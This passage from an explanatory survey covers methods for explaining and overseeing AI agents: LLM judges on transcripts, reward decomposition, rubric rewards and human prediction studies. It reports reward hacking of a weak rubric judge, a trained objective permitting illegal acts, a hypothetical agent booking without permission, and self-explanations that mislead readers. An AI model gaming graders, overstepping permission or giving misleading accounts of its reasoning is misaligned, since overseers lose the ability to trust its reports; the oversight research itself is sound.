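| Failed to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 1.0 |
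| Chose the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.9 |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.7 |

State-tracking errors, such as relying on an outdated constraint or mixing up two items, had the strongest association with failure. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs flagged for these errors and 73.5% of the others. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these tool-use errors were minor and that the agent could recover from them, perhaps while it attempted something more complex.

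The samples are small. The percentages fit 10 flags in 19 failed runs and 6 in 31 successful ones, although the study elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With 19 failures and 31 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 2.7 is about 1.2 to 6.3. A difference this large would appear by chance in roughly 3% of such samples, and the study compared six faults, which makes a chance difference in at least one of them more likely. The finding is plausible but needs a larger study.

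The web tasks provide even less evidence about failure, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge flagged a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success, so the ratio of the two rates is infinite. Chaduvula and colleagues call such errors "hard blockers". But if the 15 flags were assigned to runs at random, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

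Larger samples would not show that state-tracking errors cause the failures. A request involving several passengers and flights might make an agent both lose track of the state and fail, for separate reasons. Chaduvula and colleagues write in their abstract that state-tracking errors reduce the probability of success by 49%, but later acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. A developer could test the causal claim by correcting the agent's mistaken belief partway through a flagged run and resampling the rest.

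### Applying SHAP to the flags

To compare this approach with older explanation methods, Chaduvula and colleagues also turned each airline run into six yes-or-no flags and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to find how much each flag contributed to the predictions. Acting against the goal had the highest average score (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and incorrect tool use (0.415). The other three flags scored between 0.090 and 0.122.

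These scores explain the regression, not the agent. They also depend on how common each flag is, because a flag that divides the runs evenly can change more predictions than a rarer one. The judge flagged 25 runs for acting against the goal but only 16 for losing track of the state, which may be why state tracking ranks second here despite its stronger association with failure.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution can't reliably diagnose what went wrong in a particular run. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they never applied attribution to the transcripts themselves. Once a run is reduced to six flags, no method can find the turn where it went wrong. Both Liu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues applied attribution to agents' transcripts, and they could often trace an action back to an earlier message. Chaduvula and colleagues also don't compare the judge's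 flags with human labels, so the accuracy of their preferred method is unknown.

### How far to trust the judges

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested how well three LLM judges detect errors planted at known steps. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct, and had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it sounded reasonable but no longer followed from the earlier steps. In one task, the judges saw a single step and everything before it, and decided whether the step followed. In another, they saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

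| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: flagged a faulty step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Single step: flagged a correct step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: reported an error when there was one | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: reported an error when there was none | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

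The judges noticed most errors but often placed them at the wrong step, usually too early. They also reported errors in about half of the flawless solutions. In a third task, Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. Even with 70% missing, the judges' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference score was 2.17, but it came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the missing steps, so it is not an independent standard.

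False alarms matter most when the behaviour is uncommon. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 transcripts contain a certain error and that a judge performs as o4-mini did on whole solutions. It flags 94 of the 100, but it also flags about 768 of the other 1,900, so only 11% of its flags are correct. A developer who has measured both error rates on transcripts that people labelled can correct the total:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

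Here that gives (0.431 − 0.404) / (0.942 − 0.404) = 5%, the true share. But if she had measured the false-alarm rate as 38% instead of 40.4%, the estimate would be 9%, nearly double.

The three judges are older models, and current ones probably do better. A rubric about a visible event, such as a missing "yes" from the customer, should be easier to apply than a check of mathematical logic. Still, these tests only measure whether a step follows from the text before it. They don't measure whether the step changed the outcome, which Du and colleagues' judges could rarely tell.

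### Rare behaviour, selection rules and new cases

Reading every transcript has an advantage over choosing five clips, because clips and small samples easily miss rare behaviour. If the rebooking agent changes a booking without permission once in 500 runs, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only an 18% chance of including a case. A set of 2,000 would contain about four. The judge still has to flag those four, which will be mixed with its false alarms, and the step that groups the results may put them under a broader heading where nobody notices them. For a serious fault, an ordinary program can help by narrowing the search first, for example by listing every run in which the agent made the booking call before the customer had replied to its proposal.

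Developers should also state how they selected the runs, as Amir and Amir did for their clips. Anyone with the agent can rerun HIGHLIGHTS and see what it left out. A report on transcripts would need to give the rule for choosing runs, the rubric, the judge model, how many flags there were and how many a person checked. The choice of runs can change the conclusion. The walkthrough in Transluce's *Search and clustering* starts by filtering for failed runs, which makes sense for finding possible problems. But Chaduvula and colleagues found poor error recovery in 68.4% of failed airline runs and in almost exactly the same share of successful ones. If they had looked only at the failed runs, it would have seemed the main problem.

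The reasoning trace creates a further problem that didn't arise with game agents. GPT-4-turbo had to infer a game agent's habits from its actions, while a judge that reads a transcript also reads the agent's own account of its reasons. After reading 2,000 transcripts from the list-order agent, the judge might well report that the agent compares fares with the customer's limit, because the agent keeps writing that it does. To check this, a developer could have the judge write one summary from the full transcripts and another from only the tool calls, results and messages. If only the first summary mentions price, the claim comes from the agent's stated reasoning.

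Lage and colleagues asked readers to predict actions that the summary did not show, which is a better test than asking whether people like the summary. A developer could write a summary from half of the rebooking agent's runs and have someone use it to predict which flights the agent proposed in the other half. Ordinary runs might not be enough, though. If the cheapest flight is usually also the last in the list, the summaries "it takes the cheapest flight" and "it takes the last flight" would predict nearly the same proposals.

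## Reward decomposition: showing what an agent trades off

If a car in a racing game swerves, its action values may show that swerving was worth more than driving straight. They do not show whether that is because swerving brought the finish nearer or because it avoided a crash, and a summary of the car's driving may not show this either. Reward decomposition shows the reason by keeping the different kinds of reward separate while the agent learns.

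### A separate value for each type of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a reward that is a sum of named types c:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

The agent learns one action value for each type, and chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The second equation follows from the first because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In the robot's game, going right at the fork has an action value of 3. The robot crosses the bridge three times out of four, so the chest contributes 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 and the broken plank 0.75 × (−2) = −1.5. Going left has a value of 2, all from the coin.

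This works only if every part is calculated for the same later behaviour. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, breaks this condition by updating each part as if the agent would go on to maximise that part alone. In the robot example, the chest part would be calculated as if the robot crosses the bridge (+6), and the plank part as if the robot turns back (0). Going right would then seem to be worth 6, but the best policy, always crossing, gets only 4.

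Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different update, drQ. It first finds the action with the highest total in the next state, then updates every part assuming the agent will take that action. They prove that each part converges to its correct value, at least when the game is small enough for all the values to fit in a table.

In a small grid world, an agent trained with HRA stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the game, but the "gold" value was calculated as if the agent could still collect the gold bars elsewhere first, so every move that postponed the treasure scored higher than taking it.

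### Why one action beats another

To explain a choice, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the values of one action from those of another, type by type. Suppose the rebooking agent can check the fares again before it replies (A) or reply at once (B), and that its reward has parts for the task, the format and the length of its output. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Task | Format | Length | Total |
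|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: check again | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| B: reply at once | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| Difference | +0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The bottom row is the *reward difference explanation*. A chart of it is easy to read with three types of reward but not with a dozen, so the researchers also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the reasons that settle the comparison:

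1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. Call the result d.
2. Find the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d. This set is MSX+.
3. Add up MSX+ without its smallest member. Call the result v.
4. Find the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v. This set is MSX−, and it shows why MSX+ could not be any smaller.

In the example, d is 0.15, and the task difference alone exceeds it. MSX+ therefore contains only the task, v is 0, and MSX− contains only the length. A is worth more because the expected gain on the task outweighs the extra length. The explanation omits format because it contributes equally to both actions.

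An example with longer lists shows what step 4 adds. Suppose A gains 0.30 on the task, 0.10 on politeness and 0.05 on format, but loses 0.20 on length and 0.15 on tool fees. The losses total 0.35, which is d, so MSX+ needs both the task and politeness (0.40). Removing politeness from MSX+ leaves 0.30, which is v. Neither loss alone exceeds 0.30, so MSX− contains both, and the explanation leaves out only the format.

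A minimal sufficient explanation proves that the listed values favour A, but not that they are right. It also does not reliably predict what would happen under another reward. Doubling the length penalty in the table would bring both actions to 0.50, but an agent retrained with that penalty would probably behave differently later in the run, which would change the other values too.

Developers can still learn a good deal from the parts, which can reveal problems that a single total would hide. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game about landing a rocket. Its designers had added *shaping rewards*, small bonuses that guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. Near the ground, avoiding a crash should matter most, but the minimal explanation there consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance. In the HRA agent, some penalties had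 large positive values, which had to be wrong because those rewards are never above zero. The researchers traced this to small errors that the training process had amplified.

### Whether the bars help people

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four targets at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did. One group saw no explanation, another saw saliency maps, a third saw a bar for each type of reward, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. At the end, everyone described how the agent decided, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

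People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but seeing only one did not significantly improve scores. When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a clearer effect (p = 0.012) than saliency maps (p = 0.086). At three of the decision points, however, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate at predicting attacks, and those who saw neither were the most accurate.

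The most interesting result concerns a flaw that the agent's play did not reveal. The agent attacked friendly units only when it had no other option, yet the values it assigned to many attacks on enemies also included large penalties for harming friendly units. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia". It arose because the training algorithm learned the value of a policy that still made random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units. Eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars. If about half of the participants saw bars and the bars made no difference, all eight would come from that half about 0.3% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker because the researchers looked for 18 themes in the participants' descriptions.

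The bars did not show which features of the game affected each value. Everyone who saw only the bars mispredicted a choice that depended on the agent's own health, a feature the saliency maps would have highlighted.

Septon and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether reward bars work better when combined with a policy summary. They trained driving and Pac-Man agents with different priorities, then asked people which of two rewards each agent prioritized, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, 127 people took part in the driving study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Half of the conditions included reward bars. Separately, the researchers chose which situations to show either with HIGHLIGHTS or at random from the agent's play.

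Reward bars improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Pac-Man, and only for people who saw no bars. Overall, bars with HIGHLIGHTS were no better than bars with random situations. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to bars may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people got 55% right with bars and HIGHLIGHTS and 44% with bars alone, but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

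Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured the bars, because the bars displayed almost exactly what the questions were about. The agents were also trained with HRA, so the bars showed the numbers that the agents compared when choosing an action, but those numbers may have been poor forecasts of the rewards they would later collect.

Seeing the outcomes of an agent's actions can make up for some of this. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed people side-by-side videos of what followed the agent's choice and what would have followed its second choice. In a study with 115 participants, people correctly identified 45% of the agents' preferences with reward bars, 42% with the videos and 64% with both. A second study with 49 participants gave nearly the same results, although 53% of its participants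 ranked the combination last.

### Splitting by type and splitting by time

A reward can also be split by when it arrives. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train an agent to predict each of its next N rewards separately, plus one number for all later rewards. Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Each step of delay reduces a reward by 5%.

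| | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Splitting by type would show 3.26 from the chest and 3.52 from the coins, but not why these values differ when both rewards total four points. Splitting by time shows that some of the reward arrives sooner, but not that it comes from the coins. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two by predicting each type of reward at each future step.

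The nearest counterpart for language models is a *process reward model*, which scores the steps of a reasoning trace as well as, or instead of, the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a score in a typical reward for reasoning:

reward = w₁ × answer + w₂ × process + w₃ × format − w₄ × safety violations − w₅ × length

Process reward models only partly resemble the drone's forecasts. Towers and colleagues' agent predicts future rewards that sum to its action value, whereas a process reward model usually grades a step the language model has already written, and its grades need not sum to a meaningful total. If a score instead estimates the chance of eventual success, the change in score from one step to the next estimates the step's advantage, which Du and colleagues measured by resampling.

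*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that process rewards may credit steps that are plausible but false. Like anyone who reads only the transcript, a process reward model would score the price-checking and list-order agents' reasoning the same, so a high score does not show that the agent acted on the step. (Rewarding the trace can also change what a model writes in it.)

### What language-model training leaves out

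Reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of meaningful parts, and a learned value for each part. The weighted reward above meets the first requirement, but many other rewards do not. For example, DeepSeek's helpfulness model gives one number, so we can't tell how much of it comes from accuracy, tone or length.

Decomposed rewards are also harder to interpret when one reward depends on another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards that count only when a more important reward passes a threshold, such as a bonus for brevity that a model gets only if its answer is correct. Developers can still add this bonus to the other rewards, but the part labelled "length" then depends on correctness too. If that part is lower for one action than for another, the action may lead to longer answers or to more wrong ones.

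The second requirement is harder to meet. GRPO, the group-based method that DeepSeek used, has no value network. A developer who has logged the parts of the reward can still split a run's advantage exactly, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose a run gets 1 for the task and −0.2 for length, the group averages are 0.25 and −0.1, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.4:

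advantage = (1 − 0.25) / 0.4 + (−0.2 + 0.1) / 0.4 = 1.88 − 0.25 = 1.63

This shows why training reinforced the run, but not what the agent could have expected from a single action at a given point in it.

The training update uses only the total reward, which loses information. Liu and colleagues consider a group of two runs with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one run earns neither reward, the other run's advantage is 0.71 whether it earns one or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, runs with the same total get the same advantage, whatever mix of rewards produced it. Liu and colleagues propose comparing runs on each reward separately before adding the results, so earning both rewards gives an advantage of 1.41. This method keeps more of the trade-off in the training signal, but it still produces no forecast for an individual action.

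Some training methods do have a critic, a network that estimates values, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows how to split a critic by type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agent chooses an action by comparing the bars' totals, so the bars show the values that determine its choice. Bars from a language model's critic would not show this, because the model samples its next token from its own probabilities without using the critic. The critic could correctly predict that an action will earn a high task reward even if the model chose the action for some other reason.

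A developer without a critic could estimate the bars by resampling. She would continue the rebooking agent's run many times from option A and many times from option B, then average each type of reward separately for each option. As with a critic, the result would show what each option leads to, but not why the agent chose one.

### Rubrics: named criteria from a judge

When no program can check an answer, developers increasingly use a rubric as the reward, which brings back some of the missing parts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, working from a reference answer. A judge then decided which criteria each response met:

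reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall had a weight of 0.9. If a response meets an essential and an optional criterion, misses an important one and avoids a pitfall, it scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.76. A developer can see that it lost the other 0.24 by missing the important criterion.

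Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, reaching 35.9% on a test of medical conversations, compared with 23.9% for training on a judge's score without a rubric. The researchers describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but harder to tune. With the single score, nobody can tell how the judge combined the criteria, so the rubric is no longer useful as an explanation.

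Even with separate criteria, the judge may credit a response for criteria it does not meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The table gives the weighted share of these criteria that all three models rejected.

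| | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, at the end | Stronger judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The weak judge's most common error was to accept a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. A chart of its scores would have shown the model improving on many qualities it had not acquired. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to limit this kind of exploitation by randomly omitting criteria during training.

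A better judge solves only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. A chart could therefore show every rubric score rising while a quality the rubric omits gets worse.

*Multi-objective reward models* are another substitute. They score a response on each of several named objectives, then combine the scores. Like rubrics, they show the trade-offs in a reward, but only for objectives that someone thought of beforehand.

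### Inferring objectives from training

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, try to find the parts of an opaque reward without a list. They need copies of the model saved at several points during training. Their method, Obj-Disco, works as follows:

1. Collect the answers that the successive copies give to the same prompts.
2. Have a language model propose objectives that could explain how the answers change, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
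3. Score the answers on each proposed objective, and keep the objective that most improves a weighted-sum prediction of the reward.
4. Check that different judges score the objective similarly and that its score follows a regular trend over training.
5. Look at the prompts where the prediction is still worst, and repeat.

To test the result, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the discovered objectives alone. Scored on the original reward, these models earned over 90% as much as the model trained on it directly. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the untrained model's score. If the untrained model scored 0.60 and training on the original reward raised this to 0.80, a new model scoring 0.72 would count as 90% despite making only 60% of the gain.

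Their safety example is more persuasive. They trained a model with a publicly available reward model for helpfulness, and Obj-Disco found an undesirable objective, such as being more permissive about illegal acts, in 20 of 34 trials. A method that chose from 15 objectives fixed in advance did so in 15 trials, which is not significantly fewer, but one that asked a language model for objectives in a single step never did. When the researchers replaced one such objective with its opposite and trained again, Obj-Disco found no undesirable objectives in ten further trials.

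People had more difficulty with the explanations. Chen and colleagues showed 20 participants sets of four examples of how a model's answers had changed, and asked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. Across 400 judgements, participants chose correctly 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the examples and 25.5% when the examples were random, with 25% expected from guessing. The test measured only whether the examples conveyed an objective that Obj-Disco had already found, not whether the model was pursuing it.

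A separate test with 16 people addressed that question more directly. They saw an answer from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four other answers. They picked the one from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the best alternative method and 20.6% for the untrained model. The discovered objectives apparently reproduce some of what training changed, though far from all of it.

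### What was rewarded and what the policy pursues

A list of rewards and weights shows what developers encouraged, which may differ from what the model learned. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, models often concentrate on the easier one regardless of the weights. If brevity is much easier to earn than correctness, a developer who gives correctness five times the weight could still end up with a model that has mostly learned to be brief.

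Obj-Disco uses both the reward and the model's changing behaviour, which makes its objectives harder to classify. An objective can get a large weight because the reward model rewards it directly, or because it tends to accompany something else that the reward model rewards. For example, longer answers might score well only because they contain more facts. Training on the discovered objectives tests whether they are enough to produce similar behaviour, but a model could behave similarly for different reasons.

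The difference could matter for the two rebooking agents. Both earned their reward for correct bookings, and on ordinary requests, resampling would give them nearly identical bars. If the developer swaps the two fares, the price-checking agent switches to the 18:10 flight, while the list-order agent still proposes the 20:45. If the customer accepts only a flight within her limit, and runs succeed 95% of the time after a "yes" and 25% after a "no", then proposing the 18:10 has a task value of 0.95 and proposing the 20:45 has a value of 0.25.

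The list-order agent is not choosing the proposal that earns the most task reward, whatever it has learned to pursue. The price-checking agent's choice is less conclusive, because an agent that had only learned to prefer low fares would make the same choice. To test whether the agent is pursuing task reward or just low fares, the developer could add a customer who wants the earliest flight and does not mind paying more.

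## Human tests of explanations: prediction, goal identification and misplaced confidence

A developer can change a customer's request and see whether the rebooking agent still proposes the cheaper flight. Most people who depend on the agent will never run that test and will instead judge the agent from a trace, a summary or a few transcripts. Researchers can measure how accurate those judgments are.

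### What researchers can ask people

| Measure | A question about the rebooking agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Which flight will it propose to this new customer? | Common sense may be enough to guess |
| Describing its method | How does it choose between flights? | Someone has to grade the descriptions |
| Identifying its goal | Which of these four goals did its developers train it for? | Researchers need several agents with known goals |
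| Finding a fault | In which of these runs did it book without permission? | Researchers have to know the faults already |
| Working with it | Should this proposal go to the customer? | People may do well without any explanation |
| Self-report | How well do you understand this agent? | The answer is only an opinion |

Self-reports are the easiest measure to collect. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers often treat good ratings as proof that an explanation works. Ratings can depend on the wording of the question and on who answers it, and they don't show whether the reader can use the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to change what people do. For example, a developer may feel well informed by an explanation but still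 be unable to find the fault in her agent.

They acknowledge weaknesses in the objective measures. Next actions are easy to score, but one action reveals little about an agent that takes thousands of them. Researchers also can't use next actions to test an explanation that names the action, or goals to test one that states the goal. They could ask about sub-goals instead, such as crossing the nearest bridge, but there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. They could also ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For people who work alongside an agent, the natural measure is the score they and the agent achieve together. Puri and colleagues, for instance, tested whether explanations helped people solve chess puzzles. The time people take is easy to record but noisy.

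Gyevnar and Towers would still collect self-reports, because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike. Comparing confidence with accuracy can also reveal readers who are sure of something false and may be worse off than people who saw no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a baseline group that gets no explanation, to check whether answers are close to random or biased.

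### Four Ms. Pac-Man agents

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards:

- *Eat dots*: +1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost caught while a pill makes it edible.
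- *Survive*: +0.5 for every time step without losing a life.
- *Lose a life*: −0.5 for every time step alive, so a quick death is the best result.

In each question, participants saw a game screen and an explanation of one agent's behaviour there, and were asked which of the four goals the agent had. The explanation was a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, or a SARFA saliency map. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each type of explanation, giving 400 answers per type.

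Someone who guesses at random gets 100 of 400 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 8.7 answers. About 95% of the time, they would get between 83 and 117 right.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Correct answers | Standard deviations from chance | Reported understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 213 | +13.0 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 140 | +4.6 | 3.01 |
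| Next action in words | 28.7% | 115 | +1.7 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 91 | −1.0 | 3.23 |

The videos and the reward forecasts beat chance. The other two scores are compatible with guessing.

This calculation treats all 400 answers as independent, but one person's answers are related. Someone who misreads the reward forecast will probably get several questions about it wrong for the same reason. At the extreme, if each person got either all four right or all four wrong, the 400 answers would provide only as much information as 100, and the distances from chance would be half as large. The distance would be 6.5 for the videos, still far above chance, and 2.3 for the reward forecasts, only just above it.

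The real problem was probably milder. If the answers about videos had been independent, about 5 people would have got none right and about 8 would have got all four, compared with the actual 9 and 11. Answers to the same question are also related, because five people answered each one and a confusing screen could affect them all. There was also only one trained agent for each goal, and adding participants would not fix that.

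When people saw reward forecasts, they identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, since only that agent predicted negative rewards. They identified the agents with the other three goals about 30% of the time. When the explanation described the next action in words, they identified the agent whose goal was to survive 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" for 36% of all questions about this explanation, so this tendency would often have made them right about that agent.

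With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect a network with a given goal to rely on whatever they themselves would look at. If so, people can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate map, much as some of Lage and colleagues' simulated readers inferred the wrong policy from accurate clips.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People said they were confident or very confident in 188 answers about saliency maps, and about 24% of those were right. They were very confident in 48 answers about the next action, and 20.8% of those were right. Higher confidence usually went with higher accuracy only for the videos. People also reported understanding the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy with those sentences was little better than guessing. They rated the reward forecasts lowest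 for understanding, although these came second in accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between a person's reported understanding and accuracy within any type of explanation.

The most useful explanation in this study showed behaviour without giving reasons for it. The study had no group without an explanation, but the next-action sentences come close to one, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such sentences as a baseline. The low scores may be partly due to the survey itself. Some participants said the explanations or the task confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the initial comprehension questions.

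### Predicting answers to changed questions

For language models, the usual test is to change a question slightly and ask a reader to predict the model's new answer. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets the reader do this. According to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a reader who has seen a question, the model's answer and its explanation forms a mental model of how the language model behaves. For each new question, the reader either infers the model's answer or concludes that the explanation gives no basis for inferring one. A good explanation should be general, supporting inferences about many new questions, and precise, so that those inferences match the model's actual answers.

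"I propose the cheapest flight within the limit" is a general explanation because it implies a choice for any list of fares, whereas "The 20:45 seemed suitable" implies almost nothing about other lists. If the list-order agent gave the first explanation, it would be general but imprecise.

Readers can often predict the answer without any explanation, so later studies measure the improvement. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the same predictor answer twice, first with only the original question and answer, then with the explanation as well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

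normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, and the normalised gain is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement of a second case that differed from the first in one or two features. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

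Much of this gain remained when a different model wrote the explanations. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with another model's explanations of the same answers. Across the families tested, the difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack, but a reader gets most of the benefit from any competent explanation of why someone might give that answer.

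All five predictors were wrong for about 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers exchanged the men and women, it swerved, so anyone who had believed the principle would have wrongly predicted that it would drive straight on again.

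*Would this change your answer?* sets a harder test, because the predictor already has the full transcript and an explanation has to add something to it. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". A predictor had to say whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour. Giving it any of three tools that read the model's internal activity did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

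### When people make the predictions

Those predictors were all language models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a changed version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

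The rise in accuracy amounts to about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help people, but their data support only the narrower claim that explanations make people much more confident and may make them slightly more accurate. Even the rise in confidence is hard to interpret, since people always saw the explanation second and may have felt surer because they had already thought about the question.

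The participants' comments show that people did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One person predicted correctly at first. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, they inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and changed to the wrong answer.

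Reading the reasoning trace doesn't seem to solve this. Levy and colleagues asked people to pick which sentence of a trace had influenced a later one. People scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and even the best participant got only 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI predicted a better score, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

The participants often agreed, though. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. Reviewers who all read a trace the same way may therefore all be wrong. Participants scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that its traces misled people, but with only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

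### Tests on agents' runs

An agent's run is much longer than an answer to one question, so its layout matters more. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a flow chart and marks failed actions in red. For each of ten runs, twenty people answered one multiple-choice question, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. Each person saw five runs in VibeTrace and five in the coding tool's ordinary log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

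Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, got a less encouraging result with an agent that searches the web. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using either its ordinary trace or a new display. The new display listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made, with links to the relevant steps. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are derived from the paper's reported averages.

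| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
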